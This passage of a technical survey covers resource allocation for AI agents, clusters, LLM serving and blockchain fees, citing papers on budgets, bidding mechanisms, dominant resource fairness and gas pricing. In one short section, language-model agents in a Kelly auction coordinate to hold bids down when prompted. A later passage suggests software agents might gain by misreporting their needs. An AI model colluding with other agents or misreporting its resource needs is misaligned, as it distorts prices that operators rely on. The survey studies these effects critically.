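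Dividing the budget in proportion to what each phase had spent in earlier runs scored only about one point below the best version of ZEBRA, and it needs only logs of those runs rather than estimated curves. On a question-answering pipeline with three phases, ZEBRA kept 92.4% of normal quality, compared with 82.9% when the controller divided the budget itself, but equal shares did as well as ZEBRA. Estimating the curves also used the equivalent of about a third of the tight budget, and the main results don't include this spending. When the controller's own spending came out of the same budget, ZEBRA kept its advantage at 80% of normal spending, but at 50% the advantage on question answering was no longer statistically significant.

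ZEBRA assumes that each further dollar adds less than the one before, but on a hard problem the first few thousand tokens may achieve nothing. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found that a small mathematics model's accuracy followed S-shaped curves, staying near zero up to some length, then rising steeply, then gaining little more. Their method, CLEAR, also charges one price per token, but it gives no tokens to a problem whose expected value is less than the cost of all the tokens it would use. A separate small model reads each problem and predicts how many tokens it needs before accuracy starts to rise. CLEAR uses the same curve shape for every problem after that point, so a single number describes each problem. When tokens were very scarce, CLEAR reached up to three times the accuracy of dividing them equally.

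There isn't always a price that makes demand equal the budget, although Wan and colleagues write that there is. If a problem is worth funding only above a certain amount, its demand jumps from zero to at least that amount as the price falls, so total demand can skip past the budget. The resulting gap matters little in their tests, where 500 problems share each budget.

### Bidding for a share of one resource

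When the agents have different owners, each has a reason to misreport its curve. The Kelly mechanism avoids curves and asks each agent for one number, a bid that it will pay in full. The resource must be divisible, and each agent gets the same fraction of it as its bid is of all bids. Therefore

price per unit = total bids ÷ capacity

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, asked whether language-model agents in this mechanism would compete or coordinate. In a simple case, two agents share one unit of capacity, and each values a full unit at 2:

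| | Each bids | Each gets | Each one's profit | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.5 | half | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coordinating | 0.1 | half | 0.9 | 0.2 |

When both agents bid competitively, neither can gain by changing only its own bid. Agents based on Google's Gemini Pro settled on competitive bids when the prompt told them to maximise their profit in the current round. They moved to low bids when the prompt described ten rounds, explained that everyone saves money by lowering bids together, and advised them to punish an opponent that bid high. This shows that the models can carry out a plan to hold bids down, but not that they would produce one without such a prompt.

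Yao and colleagues call the low bids socially optimal because they count only the bidders' profits. In this example, though, both agents get the same half as before and just keep more of their money. The low bids also make the price less useful as a signal. Another unit of capacity would be worth 2 to either agent, but the price falls from 1 to 0.2, so an operator that used the price to decide whether to buy more machines would buy too few. This weakness of the signal doesn't depend on any mistake by the models.

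Yao and colleagues also found that the models stopped coordinating and behaved somewhat erratically when there were more than two agents and they saw only the sum of the bids. An agent needs only the sum to calculate its profit, but the models seemed to need the individual bids to judge whether the others were bidding fairly.

Even when agents don't coordinate their bids, the Kelly mechanism loses some value because a large bidder bids less to keep the price down. Suppose one agent values the unit at 2 and the other at 1. Giving the whole unit to the first agent would yield the best total, 2. In equilibrium the agents bid 4/9 and 2/9, so the first agent gets only two-thirds of the unit and the total is 1.67. When no agent has increasing returns, the equilibrium always reaches at least 75% of the best total. A payment rule that charges each agent for the value it takes from the others would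 reach 100%, but it requires every agent's full valuation curve.

Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, show that one number per agent can do much better than 75%. Their mechanism raises each bid *θ* to the power 1/*α*, where *α* is between 0 and 1, and divides the resource in proportion to the results. Every agent pays the same price per unit. In equilibrium the total value is at least

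(1 + 2√*α*) ÷ (1 + √*α*)²

of the best possible. With *α* = 1 this is the Kelly mechanism and the guarantee is 75%. With *α* = 1/4 the guarantee is 89%, and with *α* = 1/100 it is above 99%. In the example with values of 2 and 1, setting *α* to 1/4 raises the total from 1.67 to 1.82. A designer can't go all the way to zero, because the highest bidder would then take everything and the guarantee would collapse.

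Most of the Kelly mechanism's loss comes from its rule for dividing the resource, and a better rule can remove that loss without requiring agents to submit more numbers. The proof assumes that agents play their equilibrium strategies and compete for one divisible resource. The erratic bidding that Yao and colleagues saw suggests that language models may not always play their equilibrium strategies.

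### Prices for services that depend on one another

Most AI services need several resources at once. In *Real-Time AI Service Economy*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) find that whether separate prices can coordinate such services depends on the graph of dependencies. In a tree, any two groups of services that share a resource either don't overlap or are nested, one inside the other. For instance, transcription and translation may share a GPU, while every service passes through the same gateway. Series-parallel graphs, built by placing stages one after another or side by side, have the same property. If agents also treat the services as substitutes, some set of prices supports the best allocation.

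When dependencies cross, this can fail. Suppose a system has one GPU slot, one database connection and one network link, and three tasks worth 1 each:

| Task | GPU slot | Database connection | Network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |

Any two of the tasks have a resource they both need, so only one task can run. If every resource costs slightly less than 0.5, all three tasks are worth running, and demand for each resource is twice the supply. If every resource costs slightly more than 0.5, none of the tasks is worth running. A rule that adjusts prices to demand will keep alternating between excess demand and no demand.

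Setting different prices for the resources doesn't help. If task 1 runs, the network link is idle, so its price must be zero. The database connection and the GPU slot must then cost at least 1 each to prevent tasks 2 and 3 from running. But task 1 needs both, so it would cost at least 2 and is worth only 1.

Lovén and colleagues note that the guarantee for trees also fails when an agent's tasks share a limit, such as a budget or token cap. For example, suppose an agent with 10 credits buys two services at 5 each. If the price of one rises to 7, the agent may keep that one and drop the other, whose price hasn't changed. The services then no longer act as substitutes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover agents with the kind of budget that R³-Bench studies, even when the graph is a tree.

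Lovén and colleagues simulated markets of this kind with simple software agents instead of language models. Under heavy load, prices in a tree stayed constant. Price volatility (the standard deviation of changes in the logarithm of the price) was 0.112 in a series-parallel graph and 0.273 in a graph with crossing dependencies. The system dropped 49% of tasks in the tree and 99.8% in the graph with crossing dependencies. Stable prices exist for the series-parallel graph, but the adjustment rule did not reach them when the system was close to full.

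The proposed remedy is to put an "integrator" in charge of each group of interdependent resources. The integrator handles the dependencies internally and sells a single "slice" with one capacity and one price, so each group gets its own common unit. In a series-parallel system with 60 agents, price volatility fell from 0.34 to 0.10. But the integrators also smoothed their prices over time, and smoothing alone reduced volatility to 0.097. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that bundling itself steadies prices. A single capacity figure can also hide choices inside the group, such as accepting longer delays to handle more requests.

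The simulated agents always reported their true values, and an allocator that ranked tasks by those values without using prices performed within 1% of the market. Congestion, not unstable prices, therefore probably explains the dropped tasks with crossing dependencies. Prices might help more if agents could exaggerate their values, but Lovén and colleagues haven't tested that yet.

### Quality, delay and cost in one score

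Resources are one source of several numbers, and objectives are another. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, match many requests to many language-model agents at the same time. For each possible pair, small prediction models estimate the quality of the answer, the delay and the cost. Delay and cost are lower when the agent still has the earlier part of a conversation in its cache and needn't process it again. IEMAS then merges the three estimates in two steps:

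value = *δ* × quality − (1 − *δ*) × delay
score = value − cost

Here *δ* is the weight the client puts on quality. The system combines the objectives into one score for each pair, discards pairs with a negative score, and picks the matching with the highest total, subject to a separate limit on how many requests each agent can handle.

Suppose a careful agent has a quality of 0.9 and a delay of 0.4, a quick one has a quality of 0.7 and a delay of 0.2, and both cost 0.1. With *δ* = 0.5, both score 0.15. With *δ* = 0.8, the careful agent scores 0.54 and the quick one 0.42. Equal scores, like the equal bids in MarketBench, don't show how the agents differ, so the system needs the client's weight before it merges the estimates.

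In a test with long conversations, IEMAS reused 80% of the cached text, compared with 53% for the next-best router. Its average cost was 6.9 units, 27% less than the 9.5 units of the cheapest alternative. Liu and colleagues report a saving of about 35%, but they compare IEMAS with a router that cost 10.5 units. These gains probably come mainly from keeping each conversation with the agent that already has it cached. The other routers differ from IEMAS in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether merging the three estimates helped or hurt.

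A system can also merge objectives with prices that change. Zhu, in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, proposes to spend the next token wherever this is largest:

value of the task × gain in quality − computing cost − *λ* × delay − *ρ* × risk

Here *λ* and *ρ* are shadow prices for the system's limits on delay and risk. Like the price of an idle resource, *λ* should fall to zero when the system's delay is below the limit, whereas *δ* in IEMAS is a fixed client preference.

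In Zhu's example, a cheap model has a quality of 0.7 and a cost of 1, and a stronger model has a quality of 0.9 and a cost of 5. If risk is ignored, the stronger model is worth using for tasks with a value above 20. If the cheap model takes a wrong action 5% of the time, the stronger one does so 1% of the time, and the price of risk, *ρ*, is 50, the threshold falls to 10. As with any price vector, each option still receives a single score, but the operator can raise the price of risk without changing the other prices. Zhu argues for this design on theoretical grounds and reports no experiment.

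## Computing clusters: one unit of capacity or a list of resources

A computing cluster is a group of servers that many people share. Each user submits jobs made up of smaller tasks, and a scheduler decides which task runs next and on which server. Early schedulers for data analysis handed out slots of fixed size. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2013) describes how Hadoop and Dryad, then the most widely deployed frameworks, divided every server into slots and shared out the slots as if they were a single resource.

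### What a slot wastes

In the system with 40 GPU-hours and 40 units of memory, an A task needs 3 GPU-hours and 1 unit of memory, or (3, 1), and a B task needs (1, 3). A slot that fits either kind must therefore contain (3, 3). The system has room for only 13 such slots, although it could run 20 tasks, ten of each kind. Slots of (2, 2) would allow 20 tasks, but if all 20 were B tasks, they would need 60 units of memory. A server that runs out of memory can start thrashing, spending most of its time moving data to and from disk.

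Slots would waste nothing if every task needed the resources in the same proportion. In *Multi-Resource Packing for Cluster Schedulers*, Grandl, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues checked whether this holds, using records from clusters at Facebook and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The strongest correlation, between demand for processor cores and demand for memory, was only 0.41 at Facebook and 0.33 at Bing.

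Changing the size of the slots doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues replayed a day of recorded demand from a Google cluster on 2,000 simulated servers, with several slot sizes:

| Slots on the largest server | Processor use | Memory use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.1% | 23.4% |
| 14 | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| 16 | 45.4% | 24.2% |
| 20 | 40.6% | 20.0% |

Google's cluster manager, Borg, lets users request processor capacity in thousandths of a core and memory in bytes. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) calculated that rounding each important task's processor and memory requests up to the next power of two would take 30% to 50% more resources in the median cluster. The two requests could still vary independently, which Verma and colleagues give as one reason their estimate is lower than an earlier one of about 100%.

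### Serving the agent with the smallest dominant share

The best-known alternative to slots is dominant resource fairness, which Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues introduced in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). It works in three steps:

1. Each agent reports how much of every resource one of its tasks needs.
2. The scheduler divides what the agent currently holds of each resource by the system's total. The largest of these fractions is the agent's dominant share.
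3. The agent with the smallest dominant share runs the next task.

The scheduler repeats the last two steps until nothing more fits. Ghodsi and colleagues' talk on the method, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, gives an example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Agent 1's tasks need 1 processor and 4 GB, and agent 2's need 3 processors and 1 GB. One of agent 1's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so it adds 2/9 to the agent's dominant share. One of agent 2's tasks adds 3/9, because it takes a third of the processors. If agent 1 goes first, the scheduler proceeds like this:

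| Task | Goes to | Agent 1's dominant share | Agent 2's dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | agent 1 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 2nd | agent 2 | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| 3rd | agent 1 | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| 4th | agent 2 | 4/9 | 6/9 |
| 5th | agent 1 | 6/9 | 6/9 |

All nine processors are now busy. Agent 1 runs three tasks with 3 processors and 12 GB, and agent 2 runs two tasks with 6 processors and 2 GB. The scheduler needs each agent's full list to work out the shares and check what fits, but it chooses between the agents by comparing one number for each.

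The choice of number matters. Another natural rule, asset fairness, adds up each agent's shares of all the resources and equalises the sums. Suppose a system has 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, each of agent 1's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 GB, and each of agent 2's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Under asset fairness, agent 1 runs 15 tasks and agent 2 runs 20. Agent 1 then has 43% of both resources and would be better off with half the cluster. Equal dominant shares would let each agent run 17.5 tasks.

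Ghodsi and colleagues list four main properties of dominant resource fairness:

- Sharing incentive: with *n* agents, each gets at least 1/*n* of some resource, so none would do better alone with 1/*n* of the cluster.
- No envy: no agent would rather have another's allocation.
- Truthfulness: no agent can run more tasks by misreporting its needs.
- Pareto efficiency: no agent can run more tasks unless another runs fewer.

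Truthfulness matters in practice because people game schedulers. At one cloud provider, users found that the quota of slots for the first stage of a job was low, so they ran first-stage tasks in second-stage slots. At a search company that gave dedicated machines to anyone who kept them busy enough, users ran empty loops to raise their utilisation.

None of the four properties concerns what the tasks are worth. In the system with 40 GPU-hours and 40 units of memory, dominant resource fairness runs ten tasks of each kind, which happens to be the most valuable plan. It would still run ten of each if an A task were worth four times as much as a B task, even though running only A tasks would then produce more value.

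### Where the guarantees weaken

The proofs treat the cluster as one big machine and allow fractions of tasks. Wang and colleagues show that when servers differ, applying the rule to each one separately can be inefficient. In their example, one server has 2 processors and 12 GB of memory, and another has 12 processors and 2 GB. Each of the first user's tasks needs 0.2 processors and 1 GB, and each of the second user's needs 1 processor and 0.2 GB. Applying the rule to each server separately gives each user six tasks, but each could run ten if the first user got the first server and the second user got the second.

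Wang and colleagues therefore calculate dominant shares over the whole cluster. They prove that this version is still truthful, efficient and envy-free, but it doesn't guarantee the sharing incentive. In their simulation, 2% of users finished fewer tasks than they would have on a proportional cluster of their own.

A bigger problem arises when a job's needs change from one stage to the next. Grandl and colleagues describe three jobs that share 18 cores, 36 GB of memory and 3 gigabits per second of network capacity. Each job's first stage needs cores and memory, and its second stage has three tasks that each need 1 gigabit per second. Job A's first stage has 18 tasks that each need 1 core and 2 GB. Jobs B and C each start with six tasks that each need 3 cores and 1 GB. Every task takes, say, one hour.

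Under dominant resource fairness, the three jobs run at the same rate. Their first stages all end after three hours, and they then share the network for three more, so every job finishes after six hours. A scheduler can instead run all of job A's first stage at once and finish it in one hour. In the second hour, job A uses the network while job B uses the cores, and in the third, job B uses the network while job C uses the cores. The jobs finish after two, three and four hours, all sooner than under the fair schedule, even though the fair schedule is Pareto-efficient at each moment for the tasks then waiting.

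Dominant resource fairness did better than slots in simulations on recorded workloads. Ghodsi and colleagues replayed a week of Facebook jobs and found shorter completion times. In the Google replay by Wang and colleagues, the cluster-wide version used more of both the processors and the memory than slots of the best size did. Jobs with many tasks finished much sooner, but small jobs did not. About 20% of users got all their tasks done under dominant resource fairness but not under slots. Part of the gain came from placing each task on the server whose free resources best matched it, which worked better than using the first server with enough room.

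Ghodsi and colleagues also ran a small experiment on rented Amazon servers. The slot scheduler left capacity idle when each machine had few slots and caused thrashing when it had many.

### The case for proportional fairness

Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, argue for a different rule, which network engineers have long used to share bandwidth. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' task counts:

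log(agent 1's tasks) + log(agent 2's tasks) + …

In the example with 9 processors and 18 GB, it gives agent 1 about 4.09 tasks and agent 2 about 1.64, compared with three and two under dominant resource fairness. It uses all the processors and memory, while dominant resource fairness leaves 4 GB idle.

A price vector supports the plan. If each agent has a budget of 1, a processor costs 0.2 and a gigabyte of memory costs about 0.011. Each of agent 1's tasks then costs about 0.244 and each of agent 2's about 0.611, and both agents spend their whole budgets. Memory is nearly free because it is much less scarce than processors. Dominant resource fairness, by contrast, counts agent 1's large share of memory fully against it, even though some memory is idle.

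Ghodsi and colleagues considered the same allocation, which also results if agents start with equal shares of every resource and trade at market prices. They objected that an agent can gain by misreporting its needs. If agent 2 claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, it gets enough processors for 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64.

Bonald and Roberts reply that an agent benefits from lying only if it knows what the others need. In one of their examples, an agent that needs half a unit of a resource gains by claiming two-thirds of a unit but loses by claiming a whole one. They also simulated an agent that told the same lie throughout while other jobs came and went at random, and none of the lies they tried helped the agent. This defence depends on users not knowing which jobs are running. Software agents that can check the queue before every request might know enough to benefit from lying.

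The main argument for proportional fairness is that jobs run faster. Bonald and Roberts simulated two kinds of job, one needing ten times as much processor capacity as memory and the other the reverse. When both kinds were equally common, jobs ran faster under proportional fairness than under dominant resource fairness, especially under heavy load. When three-quarters of the jobs were processor-heavy, proportional fairness made the memory-heavy jobs much faster and the others barely slower. According to Bonald and Roberts's approximation, memory-heavy jobs run about ten times as fast as under dominant resource fairness when the processors are close to full load. The simulated jobs arrived according to a mathematical traffic model, not a recorded workload.

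### Matching a task to a machine

Fairness rules determine whose task runs next, but the task also has to fit on a particular machine. Tetris, the scheduler that Grandl and colleagues built, first discards the tasks that don't fit and then gives each remaining one a score:

score = need₁ × free₁ + need₂ × free₂ + …

The needs and the free amounts are fractions of the machine's capacity. This sum is called the dot product of the two lists. Suppose task P needs 30% of a machine's processors and 10% of its memory, and task Q needs 10% and 20%:

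| Free on the machine | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of processors, 20% of memory | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30% of processors, 80% of memory | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The first machine takes P and the second takes Q. The formula has the same form as a price vector, but it rewards tasks for using plentiful resources instead of charging them for scarce ones.

Grandl and colleagues compared the dot product with simpler scores in a simulation of recorded Facebook jobs. One of these added up a task's needs and ignored what the machine had free, so each task had a single fixed size. Compared with a slot-based fair scheduler, the average job finished 26% sooner with that score and 40% sooner with the dot product. The rest of the scheduler stayed the same, so this is one of the few direct tests of whether one number per task is enough. However, the fixed size only ranked the tasks, and the scheduler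 still checked every resource separately before placing a task.

The number of resources on the list mattered even more. When Tetris tracked only processors and memory, the gain fell from 40% to 15%. Without data on disk and network use, the scheduler put tasks that competed for those resources on the same machine, where they slowed each other down while still occupying their cores and memory.

Grandl and colleagues also ran Tetris on a real cluster of 250 servers, using a workload of over 100 jobs they had constructed. Tetris finished all the jobs 29% sooner than a slot-based scheduler and 27.5% sooner than dominant resource fairness. The 27.5% figure doesn't measure the effect of the dot product alone, because Tetris also favoured jobs with little work left and tracked disk and network use, which the fairness scheduler didn't track.

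Tetris achieved these gains with little unfairness. It chose its next task from the three-quarters of jobs furthest below their fair share. In the simulation, fewer than 6% of jobs ran slower than under a fair scheduler, and none by more than about 10%.

### How Borg's scoring changed

Borg runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Its first scoring rule combined all of a machine's resources into a single number and placed each task where it raised that number least. In practice, this spread the work over all the machines, which left each one some room for sudden increases in load but made large tasks hard to place. If ten machines are each a tenth full, 90% of their total capacity is free, yet none of them can take a task that needs a whole machine.

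The opposite rule, best fit, fills machines as tightly as possible. It keeps some machines empty for large tasks, but it leaves little margin when users underestimate their needs and hurts jobs whose load comes in bursts. Google settled on a hybrid designed to reduce stranded resources, such as free memory on a machine with no free processors. Verma and colleagues report that the hybrid packs tasks 3% to 5% more efficiently than best fit.

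This history is weak evidence against using a single number. Best fit and the hybrid also rank machines by a score, and the first rule's main fault was favouring emptier machines. The hybrid did better by counting the imbalance between resources, which a scheduler can measure only if it tracks each resource separately. Borg also tracks them separately when it decides which jobs to admit. Each user has a quota for processors, memory and disk at a given priority, and Verma and colleagues write that these quotas reduce the need for rules like dominant resource fairness.

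Google has since changed how Borg places virtual machines, the simulated computers that Google rents to cloud customers. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scheduler now compares servers on one criterion at a time and moves to the next only to break a tie. Packing is one of the last criteria, so improving it can't harm a more important goal. The packing score favours placements that leave processors, memory and storage free in combinations that future customers are likely to want.

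When a scheduler applies its criteria in strict order and measures an early one very precisely, ties almost never occur and the later criteria have no effect. Ling and colleagues had this problem when they added a prediction of how long each virtual machine will last. A long-lived machine can keep a server occupied that would otherwise soon be empty, so they scored each placement by how much time it would add before the server emptied. They then rounded this extra time to coarse steps, such as 30 minutes, 60 minutes and 24 hours, so that many servers tie and the packing score can decide between them.

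Some of their results come from live operation. In a trial on a whole group of servers, stranded processing capacity fell by 3% (with a statistical uncertainty range of about 0.5% to 5.5%) and stranded memory by 2% (0.2% to 3.8%). Google then used the method for about a year on every server of one product family, and the share of empty servers rose by four percentage points. These gains come from predicting lifetimes, so they show that a scheduler with ranked criteria works at scale, but not whether it beats a single score.

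### Prices for a hundred thousand servers

CvxCluster, the 2026 scheduler that places tasks by priority minus resource cost, computes its shadow prices for each type of server as if tasks could be split across several servers. This assumption turns a very hard problem into a linear one.

Suppose a processor costs 0.5 and a gigabyte of memory costs 0.1. Task A has priority 4 and needs 4 processors and 8 GB, so it scores 4 − 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Task B has the same priority but needs 6 processors and 2 GB, so it scores 0.8, and A goes first. If memory becomes scarce and its price rises to 0.3, A scores −0.4 and B scores 0.4, so B goes first.

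Nnorom and colleagues also tested a version with only one price list for the whole cluster. With 10,000 tasks on 250 servers, it ran 2,566 times as fast as the exact solver, and the total priority of the placed tasks was 2.2% below the optimum. Separate lists for each type of server reduced that gap only to 1.8%. They didn't test a single price for processors and memory combined, which would have been more relevant to the choice between a common unit and a list.

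The method also handled a million tasks on 25,000 servers in 134 seconds. The exact solver found no plan within ten minutes for an instance a tenth of that size. More than 90 of those 134 seconds went into placing the tasks one by one, so computing several prices took less than a third of the time.

Most of the other tests replayed a month of recorded demand from Microsoft's Azure cloud in simulation. With 100,480 servers and proportionally more work, a round of scheduling took 43 milliseconds. In another test, Nnorom and colleagues kept 785 servers but made tasks arrive faster and shortened them to match. At nearly 100,000 times the original rate, the scheduler still placed over 19,000 tasks a second. According to the abstract, it sustains 500,000 times the original rate, but the results section reports that at that rate the queue grew faster than the scheduler could clear it.

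In a further test using Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, CvxCluster had about 38 times the throughput of DCM, a scheduler based on a general constraint solver. The test used real Kubernetes software but simulated the 785 machines, and CvxCluster has no published results from live operation yet.

An ordinary processor on a server with GPUs could cost the same as one elsewhere, so allocating by price alone could put tasks that didn't need a GPU on those servers. Nnorom and colleagues added a penalty for such placements and raised the priority of GPU tasks. With these changes, CvxCluster matched the exact solver's result for up to 10,000 tasks and was as much as 210 times as fast.

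### Tokens as a unit for serving language models

Companies that serve language models must also divide GPUs among many users. A simple fairness rule is to keep a running total of each user's tokens, often with a higher weight for output tokens, and serve the user with the lowest total next. Like slots, these totals measure every request in a common unit, but requests with equal token counts can put very different loads on the hardware.

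While a model writes an answer, it keeps data about every earlier token in GPU memory. For a request with *p* input tokens and *q* output tokens, the memory use added up over all the writing steps is roughly

*p* × *q* + *q*²/2

Suppose each output token counts double. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens and one with 200 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens then both count as 10,200. By the formula, the second uses about 13 times as much memory over time, while the first needs much more processing before the answer begins. A scheduler could instead track each user's share of memory and of processing time and serve the user with the smallest dominant share. It would have to update the shares as the model writes, since the length of an answer isn't known in advance.

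Model providers often set a separate limit for each resource but bill in a single unit. Anthropic, for example, limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute separately, but charges for everything in dollars. Suppose the limits per minute are 50 requests, 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. An agent that summarises 3,000-token documents in 100 tokens each reaches the input limit after ten requests. One that writes 1,000-token answers to 100-token questions reaches the output limit after eight. If the two agents share an account, nine requests from the first and seven from the second fit into the same minute, because the first uses mostly input tokens and the second mostly output tokens.

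The bill is the sum of input and output tokens, each multiplied by a fixed price. An agent that sees only these prices can't tell whether input or output capacity is short until it reaches one of the limits.

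## Blockchain fees: one price for all resources or one for each

Public blockchains also publish their prices, but these prices move with demand. Anyone can submit a transaction, such as a payment or a call to a program stored on the chain. Every full node (a computer that keeps the whole record) has to process it. The system can therefore handle only as much as a modest node can, so users compete for computation, bandwidth and storage.

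Many blockchain users are programs, such as trading bots. They belong to different owners, and no operator knows what their tasks are worth. In this respect, they are more like AI agents from many organisations than the jobs in a company's own cluster are. For years, Ethereum charged for everything in a single unit, gas, but it is now moving in stages towards several prices.

### Gas, targets and limits

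Ethereum produces a block of transactions every 12 seconds. A block can contain at most 60 million gas, which is the limit. The target is half of that. A block may exceed the target, which leaves room for bursts, but the price per unit of gas, called the base fee, then goes up. Wu, Leonardos and colleagues (2026), in *More Meters or More Prices?*, give the rule as

new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (*G* − *T*) ÷ 8*T*)

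where *G* is the gas in the latest block and *T* is the target. A full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Ten full blocks in a row, which take two minutes, more than triple it. The network destroys the base fee, and users can add a tip for whoever assembles the block.

Developers set the fixed amount of gas for each operation to reflect the work it causes, and a mistake can leave the network open to attack. In September 2016 an attacker slowed down the whole network by exploiting the low price of EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of a stored program. Diamandis and colleagues recount that the correction came a month later and required a change to the software that nodes run. The operation is too cheap again, according to *Glamsterdam*, a page on Ethereum's website, because it needs two database reads.

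Wu and colleagues separate metering, which counts how much gas a transaction uses, from pricing, which sets the charge per unit of gas. A system can have several meters but only one price. Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, works this way. It counts the creation of state separately, meaning the accounts, programs and stored values that every node has to keep permanently. One base fee still applies to both counts, and *G* in the formula becomes the larger of the two, so the fee rises if either count is above the target and falls only if both are below it.

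### How much capacity a common unit wastes

If there is only one limit, it must ensure that no permitted block overloads any resource. Lavee, Nisan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Blockchain Need Multidimensional Transaction Fees?*, prove that the best safe unit charges each operation its largest share of any capacity:

gas for operation *i* = the largest value of *w*ᵢⱼ ÷ *B*ⱼ over all resources *j*

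Here *w*ᵢⱼ is how much of resource *j* the operation uses, *B*ⱼ is the capacity of that resource, and a block is full when its gas adds up to 1.

In the system with 40 GPU-hours and 40 units of memory, an A task takes 3/40 of the GPU-hours and 1/40 of the memory, so it counts as 3/40 of the limit. A B task also counts as 3/40 because it takes that share of the memory. The limit therefore admits 13⅓ tasks, although 20 would fit, ten of each kind. Using a common unit reduces the number of tasks admitted by a factor of 1.5. Dividing a cluster into slots of 3 GPU-hours and 3 units of memory wastes the same amount.

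Lavee and colleagues calculate this factor for any system with a game between two players. The first picks an operation and fills a block with it until the gas runs out. The second picks a resource and scores the fraction of it that the block uses. The first player wants a low score and the second a high one, and both may randomise. For A and B tasks the scores are:

| Block filled with | Second player picks GPU-hours | Second player picks memory |
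|---|---|---|
| A tasks | 1 | 1/3 |
| B tasks | 1/3 | 1 |

If both players choose at random with equal chances, the average score is 2/3, and neither can improve on it alone. The capacity lost is the reciprocal, 3/2.

With *k* resources, a single safe limit can reduce usable capacity by up to a factor of *k*. When Lavee and colleagues wrote, an Ethereum block could hold 36 million gas and six blobs, which are packages of temporary data with their own limit. A single safe limit would have to count each blob as 6 million gas. A block with 18 million gas and three blobs would then count as full while using only half of each capacity.

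These are worst cases, and the loss is smaller if the designer knows the usual mix of operations. Lavee and colleagues give an example with two resources in which the worst-case factor is 2. In the actual mix, 80% of operations use both resources equally, 15% use only the first and 5% use only the second. They put the loss for this mix at 20/17, or about 1.18, but by their own formula it should be 20/19, or about 1.05. When a block is full as measured in the common unit, the first resource is 95% full and the second 85%, and the fuller one limits how much more would fit.

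The same correction helps in the running example. If three of every four tasks are A tasks, 16 tasks would fit (12 A and 4 B), compared with 13⅓ under the common unit. The loss falls from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2.

The share of capacity lost can also be larger than the share of value lost. If an A task is worth 2 and a B task is worth 1, the owners of A tasks would outbid the others and fill the whole limit, for a total value of 26⅔, compared with 30 under the best plan. The common unit admits a third fewer tasks than would fit but loses only a ninth of the value.

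The calculation assumes that transactions are small compared with a block, that each operation uses a fixed amount of every resource, and that these amounts add up. On a real chain, however, a stored value takes less work to read if an earlier transaction has just loaded it, and operations that don't conflict can run in parallel. Diamandis and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, metering a resource-intensive combination of operations as an extra resource. Lavee and colleagues point out that some resources can stay out of the common unit. A chain that pays an outside provider for storage, for example, has to charge users for it but needn't limit it in each block.

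A designer who finds the loss too large can sort the resources into a few groups and give each group its own unit. Finding the best split into two groups is already NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of resources grows. Ten resources can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and a computer can try them all, but 40 resources can be split in about 550 billion ways. The designer could also let one resource count partly towards several units. The best scheme of this kind is at least as good as the best grouping, but Lavee and colleagues leave open how to find it efficiently.

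### Separate prices and the trouble they cause

The alternative is a separate base fee for each resource, which rises when use of that resource is above its target and falls when it is below. Diamandis and colleagues derive such rules from a loss function, a formula the designer writes to describe how much each combination of resource use harms the network. The aim is to maximise the value of the included transactions minus this loss.

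Nobody can observe those values, but the problem splits into two parts linked only by the prices. Users and block builders solve one part by choosing transactions worth more than their fees. The network solves the other by setting each price equal to the harm that one more unit of use would do.

Suppose the loss for each resource in the running example is half the square of the distance between its use and a target of 40. The prices settle at 5/8 and 1/8, as before, and use settles at 40⅝ GPU-hours and 40⅛ units of memory. At those levels, the marginal loss is 5/8 per GPU-hour and 1/8 per unit of memory. The designer has to measure both losses on one scale to write the loss function, but users still see two prices.

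Separate prices can also apply to parts of the same resource. Diamandis and colleagues report that developers of Solana, another blockchain, have proposed a price for each account, because transactions that touch the same account have to run one after another. Heavy demand for one account would then not raise fees for everyone else.

Bidding is harder when each resource has its own price. With one price, a block builder can sort transactions by bid per unit of gas, and a user that overestimates its gas hardly affects the result. With several prices, Lavee and colleagues see two unattractive options. The user can make one bid for the whole transaction and list the quantity of each resource it needs, but those quantities have to be accurate. Or it can name a maximum price for each resource, but a user that values the transaction as a whole has no obvious way to divide that value among the resources.

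*One-dimensional vs. Multi-dimensional Pricing in Blockchain Protocols* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) proves that a block has a higher total value under separate prices than under a single price if prices have settled, users bid their true values, and both mechanisms choose from the same pending transactions. Prices have settled when the use of every resource equals its target. Prices that meet this condition may not exist if tasks are large and indivisible.

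Their version of gas is a weighted sum of resources, which can waste more than the safe unit of Lavee and colleagues. With equal weights, an A task and a B task would each count as 4, and a safe limit of 40 would admit only ten tasks instead of 13⅓. Separate prices also do at least as well as a single price based on the better unit, because the proof assumes only that a block under the single price never exceeds the target for any resource, which is true of both units.

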